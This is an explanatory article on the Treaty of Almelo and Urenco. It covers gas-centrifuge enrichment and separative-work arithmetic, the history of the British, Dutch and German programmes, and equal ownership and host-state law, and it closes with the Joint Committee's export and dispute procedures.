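# Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo: how three host states share control of a sensitive technology

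## Why three governments pooled a secret enrichment technology

In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop the gas centrifuge together and to run joint plants with it. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium by raising the share of the isotope that keeps a nuclear chain reaction going. Urenco, the company that came out of the treaty, enriches uranium for power companies at plants in Almelo in the Netherlands, Capenhurst in England, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico. Centrifuges of the same kind can also make the explosive material for an atomic bomb, so the three governments, not just firms, had to agree on the arrangement, and they wrote rules on secrecy, exports and peaceful use into it from the start.

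### Enrichment and the separative work unit

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in mass. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and only 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that splits when a slow neutron hits it. Most power reactors need a richer mixture, about 3% uranium-235 according to *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass, 1983), a handbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Uranium metal enriched to less than 10% cannot explode in any quantity, but the mass needed for a bomb falls fast as enrichment rises above that level. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, classifies uranium below 20% as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at or above 20% as highly enriched (HEU). Weapons-grade uranium starts at about 90%, according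 to *The Devil's Work*, an article on the physics of enrichment.

Because the isotopes behave the same way chemically, a centrifuge plant separates them by mass. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a spinning rotor. The heavier molecules collect towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle, which is why Time's *Atoms at Retail*, an early press account, compared the machine to a cream separator. Strictly, as Krass points out, rotation flings both kinds of molecule outward at the same rate, and they separate because they diffuse at different speeds against the pressure gradient that builds up in the gas. Each pass enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many machines in a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas up to the next and sends its poorer gas back down.

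Tonnes of product would be a bad measure of what such a plant can do, because a tonne of reactor fuel and a tonne of bomb material take very different amounts of effort. The industry counts separative work instead. Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, trace the idea to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 proposed giving uranium a "value" that depends on its concentration $x$ of uranium-235. Per kilogram, the value is

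$$V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The function has a convenient property: the separative work that a machine does no longer depends on the concentration of the gas it happens to be working on. The work in a whole job is then the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in. For $P$ kilograms of product, $T$ kilograms of depleted leftovers (the "tails") and $F$ kilograms of feed, SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* gives

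$$S = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F)$$

Separative work is measured in kilograms. An MIT course note defines one kilogram of separative work as one separative work unit (SWU), so a tonne is 1,000 SWU.

Take one kilogram of 90% uranium, made from natural uranium at 0.711% with tails at 0.3%. The uranium-235 has to balance, so the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms of feed, and it leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives

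$$S \approx 1.8 + 1{,}253.8 - 1{,}062.6 \approx 193 \text{ SWU}$$

The IAEA's "significant quantity", its measure of the material needed for one bomb, is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, or 27.8 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 90%. Barzashka and Oelrich estimate that producing this takes 5,360 SWU, or about 193 SWU per kilogram, in line with the figure above. The treaty text, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971), mentions an initial total capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year, or 350,000 SWU. That is enough to produce about 1.8 tonnes of 90% uranium a year, or some 65 significant quantities. The same capacity would have fuelled only about three 1,000-megawatt reactors, since Barzashka and Oelrich put the requirement for one at 109 tonnes of separative work. The initial plants would still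 have needed a great many centrifuges, because the early machines produced 1 SWU a year or less, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

More than half the work of enriching natural uranium to 90% goes into reaching reactor grade. A kilogram of 3.3% reactor fuel takes only about 4 SWU, but a plant needs about 30 kilograms of that fuel to make one kilogram at 90%, and producing those 30 kilograms takes about 119 of the total 193 SWU. By Barzashka and Oelrich's figures, a plant just big enough to supply one reactor could make about 20 bombs' worth of HEU a year from natural uranium, or 52 if it started from LEU.

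A cascade set up to make fuel has to be changed before it can produce weapons material, but American officials did not think the change would be very hard. In August 1960 George Kolstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) told a congressional committee that a cascade of 10,000 centrifuges could make reactor fuel or, after "changing the plumbing", HEU for weapons. Burr (2015) published the record of that hearing in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*.

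### Three national programmes, and how they became secret

The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, tried centrifuges but dropped them because the trial machines kept breaking down. It turned instead to gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of electricity. German scientists kept working on centrifuges. Wilhelm Groth and his colleagues had a prototype in Hamburg by 1941, and by early 1943 they had produced 100 grams of uranium enriched to as much as 7%, according to Bannink, whose 2020 history of Urenco came out of a project with Dutch, German and British campaign groups. The Allies banned applied nuclear physics in Germany after the war, but Groth continued his work almost without a break and was based at the University of Bonn from 1950.

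Captive scientists in the Soviet Union, among them the German Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe, developed a better centrifuge, a small machine that ran at high speed with less trouble. They brought the knowledge home in the 1950s. In the Netherlands, the physicist Jaap Kistemaker started work on centrifuges in December 1954 after attending a colloquium in Hamburg, by accident, as he later said. Britain already had a diffusion plant at Capenhurst for its own bombs and stepped up its centrifuge research only in the 1960s. By 1966 British engineers had an efficient design. Two years of tests convinced them that it was cheaper than diffusion, and they stopped developing diffusion.

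In the 1950s the West German research was open, and Groth was willing to sell centrifuges. Brazil tried to buy three small ones in 1954. The American occupation authorities had the sale blocked, but Brazil got the machines a few years later, after the occupation had ended. Burr describes the centrifuges as too weak to matter for a bomb.

A set of technical studies changed American minds. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) made them public. In February 1960 the contractor Union Carbide warned that a small clandestine plant would be "not too difficult" to build. It would draw about four megawatts, while a diffusion plant needed hundreds or thousands. Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country like West Germany or Sweden could produce HEU in about five years, and that even a country with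 little industry could do so in about eight with help.

Washington asked its allies to classify the research, and in July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London. Burr's documents show how much each country's choice depended on the others'. German officials accepted the argument about the spread of weapons but worried that secrecy would look like a weapons programme. Under German law, they also could not classify their work if the British or the Dutch left theirs open. Kistemaker told the Americans that the Germans had already published a good deal, including data on cascades. Only the practical know-how for building good machines remained worth protecting. Bonn announced its decision to classify in October 1960, and the Dutch government followed on 10 March 1961. The four governments never wrote the understanding down; officials later called it a "gentlemen's agreement".

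Arthur Hartman of the State Department thought that secrecy would cast suspicion on the Germans, and in March 1960 he suggested an internationally controlled plant instead, or development under Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. His superiors already favoured secrecy. Ten years later the three European governments in effect combined the two approaches by keeping the research secret but placing it in a joint enterprise with an openly peaceful purpose.

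### Independence from American fuel

Western Europe's reactors depended on enriched uranium from the United States. SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a chapter of the handbook that Krass coordinated, presents this dependence as deliberate American policy. The United States shared reactor technology but kept enrichment to itself, partly because an enrichment plant gives its owner a direct route to weapons-grade uranium, and partly because customers who needed American fuel had to accept American controls.

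European governments tried several times to get out of this position. France asked Britain for help with a diffusion plant in 1954, but the talks collapsed in early 1955 when the United States objected. France then pressed for a joint plant under Euratom, which lost its appeal once the Americans offered plentiful cheap fuel. Charles de Gaulle ended a 1957 French, German and Italian scheme when he returned to power the next year, because he did not want to bring West Germany closer to nuclear arms. At the end of 1966 Bonn and Rome again proposed a common European plant, but neither Britain nor France would give the Germans access to diffusion technology. Britain offered a purely commercial share in an enlarged Capenhurst plant, but Bonn was not interested.

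The centrifuge changed this bargaining because West Germany already had one and could pursue enrichment even if other governments refused to share their technology. Those governments could only influence whether West Germany did so alone or with partners who could watch it.

The market for enriched fuel also looked promising. Krass recalls that in the 1960s most people expected nuclear power to spread across the world, mainly in reactors that need such fuel. Bannink adds access to plutonium as a motive. Britain, West Germany and France wanted to reprocess fuel, officially to supply a new type of reactor that runs on plutonium, but the United States did not allow its customers to reprocess fuel that it had enriched. He also argues that domestic enrichment kept a weapons option open. The technology does provide that option, but this is weak evidence of what the three governments intended.

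The three governments' aims were not identical. According to *Spinning into Europe* (2002), an article that draws on released official papers, Harold Wilson's British government also used the project in its campaign to join the Common Market. It limited the partnership to the Dutch and the Germans to weaken France's leading role and its tie with Bonn, and it was willing to accept serious friction with Washington. West Germany gained a place in an industry its neighbours had shut it out of, and the multinational partnership made old suspicions about it easier to answer.

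The Dutch motive is harder to document, though a shortage of money was probably a large part of it. In 1968 Dutch researchers started a test installation at Duivendrecht with 70 centrifuges, half the number planned, because they had run out of funds for more. A few weeks later, probably on 17 December, all 70 imploded at once. Bannink, relying on Kistemaker's own history of the project, writes that the Dutch hid the accident from the British and the Germans throughout the negotiations. The ministers who met in London the following March cited "favourable" technical findings when they agreed to go ahead.

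### West Germany and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A purely German plant would have been hard for others to accept. Dutch communists had accused Kistemaker as early as 1960 of helping to build a German bomb. When the Labour MP Edwin Brooks raised the joint project in the House of Commons on 14 May 1969, he spoke of anxiety in Britain and in many parts of Europe, "not least among the leaders of the Soviet Union" (Hansard, 1969). The partners put the German pilot plant in the Netherlands, next to the Dutch one. Bannink gives the reason only as "political", but it was probably this unease about a plant in Germany.

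Critics also judged the project by whether West Germany would sign the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty, which was not yet in force, committed states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. In April 1969 Brooks asked whether the centrifuge project was conditional on a German signature. Frederick Mulley replied for the government that signature was a matter for the Germans and that Britain would ensure any agreement respected Britain's own NPT obligations (Hansard, 16 April 1969). The government therefore sought assurance in the new agreement rather than requiring West Germany to sign the NPT first. In May J. P. W. Mallalieu of the Ministry of Technology told the House that all three governments accepted that any deal must contain mutual undertakings and safeguards, meaning accounts and inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material (Hansard,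 21 May 1969).

In Article VI of the Treaty of Almelo, the three states promise, jointly and separately, that nothing from their collaboration will help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear explosives. The article expressly defines such states to include any party to the agreement that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. West Germany and the Netherlands therefore committed themselves at Almelo not to use the collaboration to acquire nuclear explosives, regardless of what happened to the NPT.

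The three governments appear to have pooled the centrifuge mainly for secure fuel and money, not to stop the spread of weapons. SIPRI's chapter finds that the earlier European schemes had a good deal to do with fuel and money and little to do with non-proliferation, and the same motives run through the talks of 1968 and 1969. Non-proliferation was a condition the project had to meet before it could go ahead.

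### From declaration to treaty

The three governments published a declaration of principles in November 1968, and on 11 March 1969 their ministers agreed in London on a plan for joint production. The project had land in Almelo by the next day. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch chronology of nuclear energy, the first foundation pile was due in early April, centrifuge deliveries were to start at the beginning of 1970, and the pilot plant was to be ready by 1 July 1971. British ministers were more guarded in public. Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology, told Parliament in April that several issues were still open (Hansard, 16 April 1969).

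By 1 December officials had sent a draft to their governments (Hansard, 1 December 1969), and by late January the Germans and the Dutch had passed it to the European Commission under Article 103 of the Euratom treaty (Hansard, 26 January 1970). Two days before the signing, the Foreign Office minister Evan Luard assured a worried MP that the partners had included "stringent security and safeguarding arrangements". He added that Italy and Belgium had formally expressed an interest in joining (Hansard, 2 March 1970).

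Joseph Luns, Lord Chalfont and Walter Scheel signed the treaty for the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany at Almelo on 4 March 1970. The NPT came into force the next day (Shaker 2016). The Almelo preamble first covers the supply of enriched uranium "for purposes other than the manufacture of nuclear weapons" and the need for a substantial European capacity, then European technological co-operation and economic integration. In it, the three governments also declare that they are ready to consider working with other countries, and commit themselves to a common policy on secrecy and to international safeguards.

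The agreement needed ratification by all three states. According to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*), Britain ratified it on 26 March 1971, the Netherlands on 18 June and West Germany on 19 July, when the treaty entered into force.

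## Setting up the company, dividing ownership and placing the plants

In Article I of the Treaty of Almelo, the three governments agreed to promote "joint industrial enterprises", the treaty's name for the companies that would build and run the shared plants. The partners then founded those companies, including Urenco, under national law; the treaty itself did not create them. According to Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025*, Urenco Limited became an English private company on 31 August 1971, six weeks after the treaty entered into force, and it remains one.

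### A treaty, a committee and companies

The treaty binds only states. It sets up a Joint Committee to supervise the work, with one representative from each government. All of the committee's decisions must be unanimous. Commercial companies own the business. Urenco Limited in London is the parent, and each plant has an operating company in its own country, such as Urenco Deutschland at Gronau.

Managers run the business, but the committee must approve some of their proposals. Under Article II, it has to approve the documents that establish the companies, any change in who takes part in them, and the sites of major installations. It also approves research programmes that the governments fund jointly. Until the companies finished the initial plants, which provided the first 350 tonnes of annual capacity, the committee also had to approve main contracts containing clauses with major financial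 implications.

According to Urenco, the committee has no role in day-to-day operations. The company's board decides on investments, and in 2025 it approved a further expansion at Almelo. Section 172 of the UK Companies Act requires the directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders and to consider employees, suppliers, the environment and the company's reputation, among other things. The section does not list non-proliferation, so the governments have to look after it themselves.

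Article II(7) makes it the companies' duty to carry out the committee's directives, but in English law a treaty alone puts no obligation on a private company. A government that wants Urenco to obey a directive must therefore have another way to compel it, such as shareholder votes, a clause in the company's constitution, or a permit the company needs. Britain and the Netherlands own shares and can use any of these, but the German government owns none and has to rely on its own law and on the company documents that the committee approved.

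### What the host state's law covers

The treaty does not create an international organisation or give the companies any immunities, so each plant is subject to the law of the country where it stands.

In Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation licenses and inspects the Capenhurst site. It publishes a report on the site every six months, most recently ONR (2026), and sends it to members of a local stakeholder group. In Germany the states administer nuclear law on behalf of the federal government, so Gronau's licence came from a ministry in North Rhine-Westphalia. According to Urenco Deutschland's accounts, the ministry granted the licence on 14 February 2005, with no end date, for up to 4,500 tonnes of separative work a year. Nuclear Engineering International's *Managing Urenco's centrifuges* says licence conditions forbid Urenco to accumulate more waste than is absolutely necessary. This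 is one reason the company is now working out how to dismantle and reuse old machines.

The same goes for police and courts. Employees, suppliers and neighbours can sue a Urenco company, which cannot plead immunity. The treaty text published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office expressly places the investigation and prosecution of any loss of classified material "entirely within the competence" of the state where the loss happened. If a secret from Britain leaks in the Netherlands, the Dutch authorities alone decide whether to charge anybody, but Britain has a right to be told without delay.

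The treaty contains no tax exemption either, so a host state can tax the profits the company makes on its territory. The shareholders divide the dividends equally wherever the uranium was enriched, but the local taxes and most of the jobs go to the host. The host is also left with the depleted uranium and a plant that will eventually need dismantling. Urenco sets money aside for both, and in 2025 it added €38 million to its European provision for depleted uranium and €44 million to its provision for decommissioning.

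The three governments could have chosen a chartered international body instead. States create such a body by treaty and give it legal personality, and each host country then signs an agreement limiting its own powers over the premises. Typically, the host's officials may not enter without permission, national courts cannot hear most claims against the body, and it pays no tax on its income. CERN, the physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, works like this. The Euratom treaty also offered an intermediate form, a "joint undertaking" that could receive tax relief, but Britain was not yet a member of Euratom in 1970.

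For shared enrichment, the main advantage of a charter is that no host could close the plant by an ordinary statute or licensing decision without breaking an international agreement. The staff would also answer to all the members rather than to a company under one country's law. But the body would need its own safety rules, and without police or criminal courts it would still depend on the host to deal with crimes such as the theft of a drawing. Immunity would also leave neighbours with less protection, which is a drawback for a plant that holds large amounts of uranium hexafluoride.

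A company is also easier to finance than an intergovernmental body. In 2007 the European Investment Bank (EIB), the European Union's lending arm, signed loans of €140 million for Urenco's British plant and €60 million for its Dutch one. *Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (EIB, 2007) describes them as part of a €430 million expansion, for which Urenco had completed two environmental impact assessments. An intergovernmental body can also borrow, but it is harder to see how private power companies could have owned a third of one.

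### Equal ownership

Under Article I(3), each government has the right to take part in the companies "on a basis of equality of interest" with the other two. It can hold the stake itself or nominate a commercial firm to do so. The right covers only ownership, and the treaty does not guarantee any state an equal share of the plants, jobs or orders.

The partners had organised their centrifuge work quite differently before they pooled it. Annex I lists who held each country's patents and know-how. In Britain, the holders were the government and the UK Atomic Energy Authority. In the Netherlands, they were the government, a reactor research foundation and the company Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland. In Germany, they were the federal government and three limited companies.

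Urenco is still owned in equal thirds. It reports that the British government now owns its third through Enrichment Investments Limited. The Dutch government owns another through Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, which also appears in the 1970 annex. The German third belongs to two power companies, E.ON and RWE, which each hold half of it through a chain of holding companies. For 2025 the board declared or recommended dividends of €300 million, which comes to €100 million for each third and €50 million each for E.ON and RWE.

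The shareholders cannot change this pattern on their own, because under Article II(5)(e) the committee decides whether any proposal to alter the composition of the companies may proceed. This power has mattered whenever an owner planned to sell.

Urenco's shares are divided equally among the three countries, but the governments' roles differ. The British and Dutch governments are both shareholders and supervisors, so if either blocks a sale on security grounds, it also gives up part of its own dividend. The German government owns no shares. That probably makes it freer as a supervisor, because it loses no dividend by refusing a sale, but it also has no vote at shareholders' meetings.

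### Paying for unequal contributions

Equal shares were a problem because the three countries were contributing machines that were not equally good. In 1970 nobody could say for certain whose was best, and each country had a reason to overstate the quality of its own. According to Bannink, the Dutch were hiding the destruction of their test installation at the time. Annex I deals with this by postponing the valuation.

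Existing patents and know-how stayed with their owners. Each government had to try to get the joint company a free licence, with the right to grant sub-licences, to use them for work within the collaboration. Once the companies had chosen a design for the first joint plant, an Evaluation Group with one member from each of the three countries was to hear evidence from the owners and judge how much each country's technology had contributed to that design. The group would also fix a percentage royalty on the value of plants built to it. The committee then had to choose a period, add up the value of the plants firmly committed in that time, and have the company pay each country its share.

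If $p$ is the royalty rate, $V$ the value of the plants committed in the period and $c_i$ the share of the design that the group credited to country $i$, the payment is

$$R_i = p \, V \, c_i, \qquad c_1 + c_2 + c_3 = 1$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rate was 2%, the plants were worth £100 million and a country had contributed half of the chosen design. That country would receive £1 million. A country that had contributed nothing to the design would receive no payment, but it would still own its third of the company.

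The payments were temporary, since they covered one design and a fixed period. The company owned everything that came out of the joint research afterwards. An inventor could file the first patent application in his own name where necessary, but had to assign the rights to the company within six months. The company grants free licences for work inside the collaboration. Firms in the three countries can also get licences on reasonable commercial terms for purposes other than enriching uranium by centrifuge, such as making other fast-spinning machines.

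The annex also bars each government from challenging the patents of the other two or of the companies, and from helping anyone else to do so. Licensees have to accept the same condition. This keeps the partners' technical rivalry out of the patent courts, but it can leave a weak patent in force.

A government that left Urenco could keep its pre-1970 patents, but these lost value as the centrifuges changed. The joint company owns the rights to each newer generation. Over time, this arrangement probably tied the partners together more firmly than their equal shares did.

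### Giving up the right to go alone

Pooling would have achieved little if each government could have kept a rival programme at home. Article III(1)(a) forbids the three states to engage in commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the collaboration, or to "promote or assist" it in any way. The ban covers only commercial use of the centrifuge, so each state remained free to pursue diffusion or another method. It binds governments rather than private firms, although "assist" is broad enough to cover a subsidy and perhaps even a licence.

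A government that wants to start a new national research programme with commercial aims must first offer the work to the joint company, which has four months to accept. If the company does not accept, the government can go ahead by itself. Once it has results, it must offer them to the company on fair and reasonable terms and wait up to another four months before using them.

The treaty is less clear about what happens after a second refusal. Article III(2)(b) seems to allow the government to use the results. Because the ban on separate commercial enrichment is "subject to the provisions of this Article", the government could argue that it may use them in a plant of its own. A partner could reply that the research rule only settles who may use an invention, and that the ban still applies. The first reading fits the wording somewhat better, but the company can always prevent the dispute by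 accepting one of the offers.

The three states gave up separate enrichment in return for a claim to supply from the joint companies. These companies must use their "best endeavours" to meet every order for enrichment from a customer in a treaty state, even if this means building new capacity. The duty becomes absolute if someone provides the money for that capacity. For example, if Dutch power companies want more enrichment than Urenco can deliver and the other partners do not want to finance another plant, Urenco must still meet the orders if the Dutch government or Dutch firms provide the missing money.

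A partner in Urenco can insist on supply if it is willing to pay for the capacity, which answers the worry about dependence on American fuel. The company proposes the site for that capacity and the committee has to approve it, so a state cannot dictate the location and might end up financing a plant in a neighbouring country.

### The three European plants

The treaty does not specify sites. Under Article II(5)(f), the companies propose where to put "major installations" and the committee approves the proposals. Because the committee has to be unanimous, a plant on German soil needed British and Dutch consent. The first German centrifuges went to Almelo, next to the Dutch ones. The German plant at Gronau, just across the border from the Netherlands, began enriching only in 1985, ten years after West Germany became a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

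The article does not define a major installation, and it is unclear whether a new hall at an existing plant counts as one. The article also gives the committee no equivalent power over closures.

Ownership is divided equally, but the plants differ in capacity. The capacities in the table come from Urenco's *Global Operations*, and the expansions come from *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts.

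| Plant | Capacity, tonnes of separative work a year | Share of the three | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almelo, Netherlands | 5,100 | 39% | Two stages of 750 each, to about 6,600 |
| Capenhurst, United Kingdom | 4,500 | 34% | A line for more highly enriched fuel; apparently no other new capacity |
| Gronau, Germany | 3,600 | 27% | Probably about 300 |

The three plants together can do 13,200 tonnes of separative work a year, nearly 38 times the initial capacity in the treaty. Urenco had announced 2,500 tonnes of new capacity across Almelo, Gronau and its plant in New Mexico, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials inferred Gronau's share by subtracting the known amounts for Almelo and New Mexico. In June 2026 Urenco USA (2026) put the whole programme at 4,600 tonnes, but the increase was for New Mexico and the European plans did not change.

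Urenco is expanding its plants to meet demand. The value of its orders rose from €21.3 billion to €27.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Urenco's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026). Urenco plans to run the second stage at Almelo from 2030 onwards, and the Dutch plant will then have about 44% of the company's European capacity, Capenhurst 30% and Gronau 26%. Equal ownership therefore requires the British and German owners to help pay for an expansion that mostly benefits the Dutch site.

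With support from the British government, Urenco is preparing a different kind of plant at Capenhurst, to make high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), a fuel for new types of reactor that is enriched to just under 20%. Urenco plans to offer it from 2031 and expects to produce up to 27 tonnes a year at first. By the formula in the previous section, making 27 tonnes at 19.75% from natural uranium, with tails at 0.3%, takes about 1,020 tonnes of separative work, more than a fifth of Capenhurst's present capacity. Much of this work goes into reaching ordinary reactor grade, which the existing cascades can already do, so the new line could be much smaller.

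### Who makes the machines, and could a host manage alone?

Urenco buys its centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which is half owned by Urenco and half by the French firm Orano, according to Urenco's *GRI Index 2025*. *ETC Netherlands*, a page on a regional business site, lists producing gas centrifuges as one of the company's two main activities at Almelo. The centrifuges in New Mexico also came from the Netherlands, according to World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note*.

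Much of Urenco's engineering knowledge is in Germany. Its Technology and Design function is at Gronau, and the German nuclear industry association KernD says this work on centrifuge efficiency and performance takes place mainly in Germany. The treaty does not require this division. Article I covers centrifuge manufacture as well as enrichment, but no clause assigns each country a share of the manufacturing.

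A host state that took over its plant could probably keep it running for quite a long time. Urenco expected Capenhurst's first machines to last ten years, but the oldest ran from 1982 until 2016. Mike Peers, the site's chief nuclear officer, told Nuclear Engineering International that operators can leave failed machines in place and keep the plant running until enough have failed to make replacing them worthwhile. A plant cut off from new centrifuges would therefore lose output gradually rather than stop. Experienced staff already live in the host country, but the host would still need uranium hexafluoride and electricity, and it would have to maintain the pumps, pipes and control systems around the machines.

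Building a new plant is much harder. In 2007 EIB noted that only one manufacturer could supply the cascades for the expansion it was financing. For a later project at Almelo, EIB's *Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility II* names ETC as the supplier. A British government that broke with its partners could run Capenhurst for years, but to replace its centrifuges it would have to set up its own production line or buy from the company it had broken with. Germany would be better able to design centrifuges than to produce them. The Netherlands comes closest to having everything it would need, with the largest plant and a centrifuge factory in the same town, though it too would lack the engineers at Gronau.

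A state could still break away. All three countries built working centrifuges before 1970, and each has industry that could learn to do so again, though this would take years and the partners would notice. The dependence restrains a state that wants to expand on its own much more than one that wants to misuse a plant it already has, because the existing machines would keep running after a break.

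### Gronau and the German nuclear exit

Germany shut its last three power reactors on 15 April 2023. Subsidiaries of E.ON and RWE, which together own the German third of Urenco, ran two of them. The Gronau plant kept enriching uranium for reactors in other countries, because the phase-out law set end dates for power stations but not for enrichment plants, and the plant's 2005 licence had no end date.

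The plant could stay open because the German parliament had not included it in the law. No article of the treaty obliges a host state to keep a plant open, so Urenco Deutschland claims too much when it says in its accounts that the treaty guarantees the long-term continuity and stability of the business.

If Germany had closed Gronau, Britain and the Netherlands could still have objected under Article I(2), which commits the partners to promote the "establishment and operation" of the joint companies. Closing one of a company's plants is hard to reconcile with promoting its operation. Germany could have answered that the commitment concerns the companies, and that Urenco would continue to operate at Almelo and Capenhurst. The dispute would have gone first to the Joint Committee and possibly then to arbitration, but even a ruling against Germany would not by itself have restored the licence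 under German law. The German parliament probably had the power to close the plant, though doing so might have been expensive because the owners could have sought compensation, as the power companies had done for their reactors with some success.

A host state can also limit a plant without closing it. Gronau's licence allows 4,500 tonnes of separative work a year. Adding about 300 tonnes to the present 3,600 would leave the plant some 600 tonnes below that limit. Expanding beyond the limit would need a new decision from the German authorities, even if all three governments had approved the project in the Joint Committee and the shareholders had secured the funding.

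German law applies only in Germany, so using it to close Gronau would remove about 27% of Urenco's European capacity and leave the rest running. E.ON and RWE would keep their shares and collect dividends from enrichment in the other countries. German customers could still place orders under Article III, and Urenco would have to do its best to meet them from Almelo or Capenhurst. As long as Germany stayed in the treaty, it would still be bound not to start a separate commercial centrifuge business. The other partners might miss the engineers at Gronau more than the plant, because Urenco can add cascades at Almelo but would have to persuade the people who improve its machines to move.

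## Deciding jointly: the Joint Committee and the dispute over Brazil

Urenco needs the consent of all three treaty governments before it can send enriched uranium, centrifuges or technical secrets to any other country. The governments decide in the Joint Committee, where each has one vote and can block any decision. In the 1970s they quarrelled for more than two years over whether to supply Brazil, then a military dictatorship that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and for a time the dispute endangered the partnership. Britain and West Germany wanted to deliver, while the Dutch parliament wanted stricter conditions first.

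### What the committee decides

The chair rotates among the governments every year and carries no extra vote. Representatives may bring advisers, and the rules of procedure must provide for the use of Dutch, English and German. The governments split the administrative costs equally. Article II of the treaty text from Her Majesty's Stationery Office lists the committee's powers, which the table groups by subject.

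| Subject | What the committee does |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Decides any question about inspection and accounting, and makes the practical arrangements |
| Secrecy | Decides questions about classification and security procedures |
| Information and licences | Decides whether know-how may leave the three countries, and whether anyone elsewhere may have a licence to use it |
| Exports | Decides on equipment and materials that would leave the three countries |
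| The companies | Approves their founding documents, changes of ownership and major sites, and answers their questions about what the treaty means |
| Research money | Approves programmes that the governments fund jointly, and considers changes to their share of the cost |
| Technical or economic upheaval | Decides on measures, or recommends them to the governments |
| Agreements with other states | Advises the governments on the conditions |

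The committee only advises on agreements with other states because, under Article IX, the governments conclude these themselves. They must do so jointly, so each still has a veto. The committee must approve any amendment to the treaty, and each government must then accept it in writing.

Each binding directive the committee issues to the companies must be based on a decision approved by all three governments. No single government can use the committee to order Urenco to do something or to stop doing it.

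Unanimity therefore favours whatever happens when the committee fails to agree. If Urenco proposes a new export, the most cautious government can block it by withholding agreement. Once the committee has approved an export, the approval presumably stands until all three governments revoke it, so any one of them can keep it in force. The treaty has no rule on whether a government can take back its vote, which probably hurt the Dutch in the dispute over Brazil.

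### From a contract to a delivery

If Urenco agrees to enrich uranium for a power company outside the three treaty states, a single government can still stop the order at several points.

1. The proposal goes to the Joint Committee. Any of the three representatives can block it by withholding a vote. The treaty lists no grounds for refusal, so a government does not have to show that the export would break a rule.
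2. Article VII requires international safeguards on exports to other states. If one government thinks the customer's existing obligations are too weak, it can hold back its vote until the customer's government accepts more. The customer can refuse too, and buy elsewhere.
3. The state where the plant stands has to issue an export licence under its own law. Only that state can block the order here, and its partners cannot issue the licence for it.
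4. After delivery, the customer may need permission to pass the uranium on to somebody else. Whichever government holds that right of consent can refuse.

If an order needs new capacity, the committee must also approve any major site, and the host state must allow the building work. The committee's export approval covers only exports outside the three treaty states, so deliveries between them do not need it.

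Host states sometimes mishandle their own export licensing. In January 2016 the Dutch environment minister, Melanie Schultz, told parliament that the cabinet had been wrong to license the export of 1,000 tonnes of depleted uranium to Russia, according to DutchNews' *Russian export licence for uranium was wrong* (2016). Urenco had received three export licences in 2015.

Another dispute is whether exports of depleted uranium have to go through the committee. About 100,000 tonnes of it went from the Urenco countries to Russia as uranium hexafluoride between 1996 and 2009, and shipments resumed in 2019. Bannink reports that the Dutch government does not consider the committee responsible for them. He disagrees, because Article II covers exports of materials "produced or processed" under the collaboration. The wording supports him, since the depleted uranium has been through Urenco's centrifuges.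 His interpretation would let the Netherlands stop shipments from Gronau as well as Almelo, whereas under the government's reading each host decides alone. Dutch MPs have also looked for another way to influence the shipments. In a debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Nucleaire veiligheid*, the GreenLeft member Kröger proposed a motion on them that cited the finance minister's control of a third of Urenco's shares.

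### When the governments disagree

Article VIII covers disputes about what the treaty means, how a government applies it, or what a committee decision requires. A dispute goes first to the committee, which must try to settle it amicably. Since the committee consists of the same governments that are in dispute, this step mostly obliges them to talk. If that fails, they negotiate directly. Neither stage has a time limit.

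After that, any government involved can ask for arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If two governments take the same side, they appoint one arbitrator between them, so they cannot outnumber the third on the panel. The sides have two months to appoint their arbitrators, and the chairman must be chosen within three. If they miss a deadline, a government can ask the President of the European Court of Human Rights to make the appointment, or the next most senior judge who is not a national of a state in the dispute. The panel decides by majority, and nobody can appeal.

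However, any other treaty government, even one with no part in the dispute, can prevent the arbitration by objecting "on security grounds". The treaty does not define these grounds or assign anyone to check them. Almost any serious dispute about centrifuges involves security, so a government that expected to lose could easily find a reason to object.

Arbitration would in any case do little against an ordinary veto. The panel applies the treaty and general international law, and a government that votes against an export breaks neither. The blocked state would have to argue that the refusal violated some other obligation, such as the duty in Article I to promote the operation of the joint companies. That argument would be weak against a single refusal but stronger against a government that had agreed to a contract and then obstructed it.

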